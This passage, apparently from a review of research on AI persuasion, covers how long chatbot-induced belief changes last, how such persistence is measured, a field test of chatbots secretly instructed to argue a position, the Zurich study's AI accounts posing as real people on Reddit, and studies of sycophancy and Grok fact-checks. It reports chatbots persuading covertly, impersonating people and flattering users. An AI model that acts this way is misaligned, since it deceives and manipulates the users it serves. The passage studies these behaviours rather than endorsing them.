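Besides the trials on conspiracy theories and politics, three studies have follow-ups. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a model about how Republicans think about environmental policy, then rated how warmly they felt toward Republicans. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral ratings for more than two weeks. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed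 an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a model corrected misconceptions about psychology.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of immediate effect remaining | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 10 days | No detectable loss | 14% |
| Same study | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No detectable loss | 14% |
| Costello and colleagues, attack on Trump | Beliefs about a later attack | 2 months | Original belief not measured again | 42% |
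| Same study, Kirk assassination | Beliefs about a later attack | About 1 month | Original belief not measured again | 16% |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Psychology misconceptions | 2 months | Effect still present | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 positions | British policies | 1 month | 36–42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 34% | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts: AI | British policies | 5–10 months | 14% | 31% |
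| Same study, human persuaders | British policies | 5–10 months | 5%, not detectable | 31% |
| Same study, AI and canvassers | A new donation decision | About 4.5 months | Not detectable | – |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | Less than half | 16% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral ratings | Over 2 weeks | Some change | – |

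The most striking result comes from the 2024 conspiracy study, whose two-month estimate is consistent with a rebound of at most about 2.3 points, or 14 percent of the original 16.8-point effect. These numbers predate the correction, but the corrected dataset keeps the original rules for including participants in the follow-up, and the paper's abstract still reports that the effect remained after two months. Only the first of the study's two experiments had a follow-up, so the best-known evidence of durability comes from fewer than 750 people.

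Changes in policy attitudes faded much faster. In the British trials, 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after conversations on ten issues, and 42 percent after conversations on a wider set. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, only about 1 percent would have remained after five months. But in the contest with expert humans, which also used British policies, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. So most of the loss seems to happen early, and what remains fades slowly, although the two studies used different models.

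The AI's effect in the contest fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The interval around the AI's later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so about 3 to 26 percent of the original effect could have remained. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. Its advantage in fundraising was no longer detectable when people decided whether to donate part of a new £1 bonus.

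### How researchers compute persistence

The simplest measure compares the two groups twice:

persistence = difference between the groups at follow-up ÷ difference right after the conversation.

Suppose that after believers discuss their theory with a model, their belief in it falls from 80 to 65, then rises to 70 two months later. In a control group, belief falls from 80 to 79, then to 77 two months later. The effect is 14 points at first (79 − 65) and 7 points later (77 − 70), so persistence is 50 percent. Looking only at the treatment group would give 67 percent, because 10 points of its 15-point drop remained. The two percentages differ because the control group also became more skeptical.

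Something like this may have happened with the psychology misconceptions. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the gap between groups can change over time, and they note that both the comparison group and the group that talked with the AI may contribute to the change.

Lin and colleagues used a different method to estimate that a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They calculated how much each person's rating had changed from the first rating, both right after the conversation and at the follow-up. They then estimated how much the change at follow-up increased with each point of immediate change. A slope of 1 would mean that the whole change lasted, and a slope of 0 that none did. The estimate was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. In their simulations, this method detected persistence 85 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a direct comparison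 of the groups.

But the simulations assumed that the first two ratings contained no random error, and such error can look like a lasting effect. Suppose a conversation had no effect, and each person's three ratings varied randomly around a fixed opinion. Anyone whose first rating was too low by chance would seem to have risen right after the conversation and to have stayed higher a month later. If all three ratings varied equally, the slope would be 0.5, which would suggest that half the effect had lasted even though there was no effect. Adjusting for the first rating, as Lin and colleagues did, would lower the slope only slightly. The distortion is smaller when people mostly repeat their earlier answers or when the conversation changes their ratings a lot, but the American effects were only a few points.

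The Kirk trial gives another reason for caution. Costello and colleagues used a similar method and estimated that 12 percent of people's immediate change showed up in their beliefs about the later church attack, and 19 percent in their belief in other popular conspiracy theories. These percentages did not differ detectably between the debunking group and the control groups, one of which had only talked about cats and dogs. Costello and colleagues expect any change to last partly, whatever its cause, and they call the result only suggestive. Still, it means that a high figure on this measure isn't specific to changes that arguments produced.

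Comparing the groups directly in the American election trial avoids the problem. This comparison suggests that 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that none did. "A quarter to a third" is therefore a fair summary, though a quarter deserves at least as much weight as a third.

### People who don't come back

Drop-out can make a change look more durable than it was. Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 15 points in each of 100 people. Two months later, 60 of them keep the whole change and 40 have returned to their old belief, so true persistence is 60 percent. If all 60 answer the follow-up but only 20 of the 40 do, respondents' average belief is 11.25 points below where it started, and persistence looks like 75 percent.

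Researchers can guard against this by assuming that everyone who failed to return went back to their first rating. In the example, that assumption gives the right answer. In the 2024 conspiracy study, it left an effect of 12.7 points, down from the original 16.8. In the election trial, it lowered the estimate from 34 to 25 percent. In the contest with expert humans, nearly a third of people failed to return, so the same assumption would lower the AI's 14 percent to roughly 10.

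Another method gives extra weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones. Someone with a 50 percent chance of returning, for instance, counts twice, to stand in for a similar person who didn't return. This made little difference in the Trump trial, although 42 percent of believers were missing. It mattered more in the Kirk trial, where far fewer were missing. On one question, about a cover-up, the people who returned from the debunking group had been less conspiratorial than those who didn't, while in the control groups the people who returned had been more conspiratorial. Both patterns exaggerate the benefit of debunking, even when few people drop out. After weighting, the apparent month-later effect on other conspiracy theories was no longer statistically significant.

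Weighting can't make up for a very small sample. One of the follow-up tests in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* compared only about 20 people, and the difference between the groups was not significant. That result is weaker evidence of lasting change than the title suggests.

### Why conspiracy beliefs might hold their change better

One to two months after the conversations, people had kept nearly all of the change in their beliefs about conspiracy theories, but well under half of the change in their views on policies. Delay doesn't explain this difference.

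One possible explanation is that people hear different things afterwards. A voter who warms to a candidate will probably keep seeing the other side's advertisements, but someone who stops believing that Princess Diana was murdered may not hear the subject mentioned for months. This is plausible for old theories, but less so for theories that a person's friends repeat every week or that fill their social media feed. Researchers could test this by randomly sending some participants a message from the other side between the conversation and the follow-up, but no trial in the table did so.

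The beliefs may also differ in structure. A conspiracy theory can depend on a few supposed facts, and one good reply may refute the most important one. The person then needs to remember only that reply, or even just that there was one. Support for a policy depends on many considerations and how much weight the person gives each. Someone who heard 20 new statistics in favor of a policy may forget most of them within a month, and will still have their old priorities.

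Warmth toward Republicans faded quickly, which fits this second explanation, since no single fact determines how warmly to feel about half the country. But that study didn't compare different kinds of belief. A proper test would have the same model argue with the same people about a factual question, such as whether crime has risen, and a question of priorities, such as how much to spend on police, then measure their views on both a month later.

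A third possibility is that new beliefs last longer when they are true. People who give up a false theory may keep finding evidence that confirms their new view, while people who change their minds on a disputed policy find good arguments on both sides. If so, false beliefs that a model argued people into should fade faster than its corrections, which would support the truth test. This explanation is also the hardest to test ethically.

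The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the evidence that the effect barely fades comes mainly from one experiment. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes the reduction as durable, but the summary omits how long after the dialogues beliefs were measured again and how much of the reduction remained. An independent replication that measured the same conspiracy belief again after two months would be more useful than another study that measured it only right after the conversation.

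### From durability to earned influence

The idea that lasting change is a sign of careful thought comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of an argument. People who are able and motivated to do this are persuaded mainly by good arguments, a process Petty and Cacioppo called the central route. People who are distracted or uninterested rely more on cues such as the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments, which is the peripheral route. The model predicts that changes made through the central route will last longer and better withstand later counterarguments.

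A lasting change did not necessarily come through the central route. If changes last twice as often after careful thought as without it, learning that someone's change lasted should only double the odds that they had thought carefully, and odds that started low may still be low. Other routes can also produce lasting beliefs. Half a century later, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than Germans born before or after them. Some psychotherapy patients in the 1980s and 1990s spent years sincerely believing they remembered abuse that had never happened. The persistence of these beliefs doesn't suggest that anyone had weighed good reasons for them.

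Careful thought doesn't guarantee a true belief. A person who spends an hour examining an argument with a false premise may come away with a belief that is well organized and durable but mistaken. Durability is at most evidence that the person engaged with the reasons for the belief, not that those reasons were good.

Fading is just as hard to interpret. Dana, the voter who came to support a tram line after hearing about three towns where one had succeeded, ought to become less sure when she learns about the four where one hadn't. If she learned this within a month, a follow-up survey would record her change of mind as decay, although she had reasoned well both times. Some of the fading in policy attitudes may happen this way and some is probably forgetting, but researchers can't use the surveys to tell the two apart.

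Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to testing the model on AI conversations. If the AI's long, instant messages left people less time to think of objections, the model predicts that its effects would fade faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the AI kept 14 percent of its effect and the humans kept 5 percent of theirs. People may have thought about the AI's messages more carefully than the speed suggests, or careful thought may matter less to how long effects last than the model predicts. But the two percentages are too uncertain to show a difference, and the team didn't preregister the follow-up or measure how carefully people were thinking.

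An effect that lasts, especially for as long as ten months, is better evidence against the more modest worry that participants were only trying to please the researchers.

Researchers could test whether durability reflects understanding by asking people at the follow-up why they had changed their minds. If those who could still give a relevant reason had kept far more of the change than those who remembered only the conclusion, durability would be much stronger evidence of understanding. Researchers would need to ask the same question in the missing experiment on grasp, so one study could serve both purposes.

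### False beliefs that nobody has followed

No trial seems to have used an AI to argue people into false beliefs and then followed those beliefs for weeks without correcting them. Costello and colleagues came closest in their trials, but they corrected the false beliefs within minutes.

Research ethics rules generally require researchers who deceive people to tell them so as soon as is feasible. Waiting two months would give participants time to act on the falsehood, repeat it to friends or build other beliefs on it. Some might also never receive the correction. If a model misled 1,000 people and the drop-out rate matched the 14 percent in the 2024 study, that could be 140 people. The people who are hardest to reach again could also be the ones who most need the correction.

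Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, in which medical trainees took advice from an AI system with a systematic bias, then repeated the bias when they made decisions alone. People can evidently carry a model's error into work they do without it, though the experiment doesn't show how long they keep it. The follow-ups on British policies also included people who had heard inaccurate claims, but measured their attitudes, not whether they still believed the claims.

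In a more acceptable design, researchers could have a model argue as accurately as it can, ask people a month later about everything it told them, and only then fact-check the conversations and correct any errors. This would avoid deliberately deceiving participants, and it would measure the kind of unintended errors that people are likely to meet in ordinary use. Researchers would still have to warn participants beforehand that the model might be wrong, which could make them more careful than usual, and some participants would still drop out before receiving the correction.

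## Studies of AI conversation in ordinary use

In most of the trials so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it with a model. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a trip may never give it a reason to bring up politics, and can close the window if it does. Those trials therefore measure how much a persuasive conversation changes people, but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

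### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

To study both, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot with web search, file uploads and spoken conversation. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users chose Claude Sonnet 5. The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot, and the team paid them small amounts for tasks such as planning a trip or researching economic data.

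In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot's system prompt now included a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also kept it, but after eight weeks they had one conversation, during a survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

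The chatbot had secret instructions to raise basic income only when a conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation, and to make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

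| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

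The covert figure compares everyone whose chatbot had the secret instruction with everyone whose chatbot didn't, so it includes the 40 percent who never saw basic income mentioned. It estimates how much a whole population of users would shift if a company changed the prompt, and the estimate is very small. The one-point shift in the vote could easily be due to chance, and the researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. The open figure compares people who had just argued with the survey chatbot with people who had just talked to it about autumn. Everyone in the first group had the persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured its effect within minutes.

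### Rare openings and small doses

Openings were rare even though the researchers had picked a subject that comes up easily. On their platform, economic problems appeared in 1.8 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. They also cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

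But rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

So if every user had had such a conversation, covert persuasion would still have had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Much of the remaining gap probably arose because the chatbot said so little, such as a couple of sentences in a chat about a household budget, whereas the open conversation was entirely on the subject. Forgetting may also explain some of the gap. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect of the secret instruction was 0.10 SD, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways. More mentions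 didn't clearly increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

Nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted, because the team cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later. If the effect faded as quickly as those on British policy attitudes, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month.

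A pilot on the same platform comes closer to separating the effects of secrecy and rarity. During the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, a secret instruction told it to argue that social media is good for mental health, volunteer no harms, and search for supporting sources. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was undetectable by the end of the study. Eight weeks later, however, people who had used the slanted version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The pilot wasn't preregistered, but it suggests that a secret instruction can work reasonably well when people are discussing the subject anyway.

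For the openness test, the larger effect of the open conversation in the field experiment doesn't show that openness itself makes an argument more persuasive. The open conversation was also longer, more focused and more recent than the covert mentions, and everyone assigned to it had it. In *Just the facts*, announcing the model's aim made no clear difference. But like the election trials, the field experiment does show that a persuader can succeed without secrecy.

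Some users exposed to covert persuasion also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would risk losing customers this way, and that outsiders could detect the persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. But goodwill fell by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and participants sent about as many messages as before. A company that badly wanted to influence an election might accept that loss.

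The study covered one issue, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm opinions about it. That choice, the payments and the added news stories should all have made covert persuasion easier than usual. But a real company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, or train it to persuade. It could also slant answers on hundreds of subjects at once, which would give it many more chances to persuade people but also give auditors more slanted answers to find.

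### Grok and Reddit

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. If the change had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

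A month earlier, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, had revealed a more effective deception. Researchers at the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The AI accounts posed as real people, among them a rape victim and a trauma counselor, and some tailored their arguments to what a model had inferred about the person from their earlier posts. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that these comments persuaded people several times as often as human comments did, judging by the marks users award to arguments that change their view. The researchers decided not to publish the paper after the outcry.

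Everyone who posted on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, and the attempt to persuade them was open. Only the persuader's identity was hidden, but identity matters when it serves as evidence. A reader who changes their mind about rape laws partly because of what a victim went through has responded to a reason, and in this case the persuader's experience was made up.

### Influence without instructions

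Most operators don't tell their chatbots to argue for anything. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations without such instructions. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. Another model played the user in 15 different styles, such as argumentative or venting. For comparison, they told the chatbot to persuade in some conversations. When it had no such instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they analyzed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

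The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69 percent of the models' replies. An adviser who explains their advice will nearly always use it, and the reasons test requires it. The human replies relied more on negative emotion and personal experience, and a few contained threats, which the models never used. The second most common technique, framing, appeared in 34 percent of the models' replies and is more of a concern, since wording alone changed the mind of Rasmussin's patient. The audit involved no real users, so it can't show whether these techniques change beliefs.

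For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most participants then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. None of the prompts told the model to persuade. Relative to the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the prompt told the model to hold that view, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it told the model to hold that one. When the model had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

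GPT-4o therefore seems to have drawn people toward a position that nobody had assigned to it. It also argued that position better. When users gave reasons against its assigned view, it engaged with them in 83 percent of conversations when defending "not far enough", but only 25 percent when defending "too far". In the rest, it tended to change the subject or hedge. Its training may have left it with a bias, or good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge. Some participants may also have felt, after the conversation, that the more feminist answer was more acceptable. The field experiment found a similar imbalance. Although its two secret instructions mirrored each other, arguments for basic income were usually direct, while arguments against it often began by granting the policy's benefits.

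This drift doesn't always occur. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people either discussed one of 50 controversial topics with a chatbot or read a single AI-written statement about it. Opinions barely shifted after the conversations, even when the chatbot was personalized.

Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than one. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked with one model about one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. The researchers partly steered the models with a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the user's first message and never let the user change the subject.

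In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), participants rated after every session how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. People who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way, but many of them reported that the conversations had changed their opinion. Trust in language models was the best predictor of such reports. An automated classifier found fallacies in 17 percent of the users' messages and 14.5 percent of the models'.

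The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The study had no control group that went without the conversations, and it did not ask participants to rate their conviction before the first one. People who trust AI may also be more willing to credit it with changing their opinion. Some participants had little reason to change their minds. Someone who began by arguing that humans are warming the climate should still have been convinced of it after 40 exchanges. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered supplied complete data, so the sample probably consists of people who liked talking to a chatbot.

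Users may come to agree with an AI more over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, the researchers classed 21 percent of participants' behavior in the conversations as agreement with the AI at first and 28.5 percent a month later, while independent thinking stayed at around 7 percent. The increase could reflect growing deference, or participants may simply have learned that the AI was usually right.

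In *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, Sarma and Rajan analyze much more data from actual use, about 1.8 million exchanges from four public collections. They used software to estimate how the opinions in users' messages changed during conversations, and report that these opinions shifted rather than hardened. Individual users' opinions became more varied, while the opinions of all users together settled into fewer clusters, roughly as people who worry about homogenization would predict. But users' messages change during any conversation, because people ask new questions and respond to what they have just read. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the shift was a change of mind, or whether the AI caused it.

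### Chatbots that agree

A chatbot can also influence people by telling them they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines broadly as agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted. Unlike the models in the debunking trials, ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to disagree. In the study of psychological myths described earlier, models endorsed more myths when the user seemed to believe them.

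*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or lawbreaking. In one experiment, described in the 2025 preprint, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic replies left participants more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

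The same thing happens with political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Attitudes hardened because the agreeable chatbots gave people facts on only one side, not because they flattered them, though people did enjoy the conversations because they felt validated.

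This helps explain an odd result in the voice study. Frantzi and colleagues judged nearly every conversation to be sycophantic, which they defined mostly as validating people and avoiding real challenge. Sycophancy made people feel that the model agreed with them and was persuasive, but it was unrelated to how far their opinions moved. This last result isn't very precise, because there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. Its interval runs about half a point in either direction, which includes an effect as large as the drift in the group with no assigned position. Still, both studies suggest that the selection of facts affects what people believe after a conversation, and that pleasant manners affect how the conversation feels.

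*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that his new diet is improving his sleep. He asks a chatbot about it and gets five examples of people who slept better on the diet. If he treats each as a fair sample that multiplies the odds by 1.5, his odds rise from 1.5 to about 11.4, and he ends up 92 percent sure. But the chatbot chose examples that fit what he had said and would have found five whether or not the diet works, so they should have left him at 60 percent. The mistake would be hard for him to detect because his arithmetic and the facts are correct.

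A belief hardened in this way fails the truth test because the chatbot would have given equally good support for the opposite belief to someone who held it. The person may still feel that the belief is earned, since they have considered relevant facts and could repeat them to a friend. Openness is also a problem. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were least likely to discount a one-sided case when it supported their own side.

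### Asking whether a post is true

On X, users can tag Grok in a reply and ask it to check a post. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after it joined the site. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots. A chatbot that people can tag under a political post evidently gets chances to influence their beliefs that a chatbot on its own website doesn't.

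On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently.

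Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined which posts people doubt, using a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4 percent of them true. Perplexity's model, given a sample of the same posts, agreed with over 80 percent of the verdicts it could assess. The posts users doubted were therefore about as likely to be accurate as false. The debunking trials hardly address the mistake of doubting accurate claims, and a chatbot that only argued against claims would make it worse.

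Grok's answers are closer to short judgments than to the long arguments in the trials. Only 30 percent named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10 percent offered no evidence. A user who accepts an answer without a named source or link is mostly trusting Grok.

### Who would choose a debunking conversation

A person who tags Grok usually doubts someone else's post, and some only want to embarrass its author. Wack and Warren's automated coding classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question. People who believed and shared the post had no reason to ask. One encouraging sign in Renault and colleagues' data is that Republicans, like Democrats, more often requested checks on posts by Republicans, so some Republicans were presumably checking their own side. But the users asking Grok were much more likely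 to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity, so people may also be choosing the checker they expect to agree with.

The studies of sycophancy suggest that committed believers are even less likely to seek out correction, because people trust the chatbot that agrees with them and think the one that disagrees is biased. In the field experiment, the openly persuasive conversation changed the most minds, but participants rated it 0.45 SD less favorably than others rated a chat about autumn. Part of the lower rating came from participants finding the chatbot biased and pushy, which is a fair criticism of a chatbot that argues one side.

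The benefit to expect from debunking depends heavily on how many believers would agree to a conversation, and which ones. If a conversation lowers belief by 12 points, average belief among believers falls by 12 points if they all have one, but by only 0.6 points if 5 percent do. It would fall even less if the volunteers were mainly people who already had doubts and would have changed their minds without help.

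None of these studies offered a debunking chatbot to believers who were free to ignore it. To do this, researchers could identify believers in an ordinary survey and, a few weeks later, send a random half of them a link to the chatbot. The link would come with a plain description of what the chatbot does and no payment for using it. A later survey, with equal pay for everyone, would measure belief in both halves, including people who never opened the link. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the offer. Dividing that difference by the share of the invited half who used the chatbot would estimate the effect on those who chose to talk, as in the field experiment. The first survey would also show whether the people who clicked had been the most certain believers or the least.
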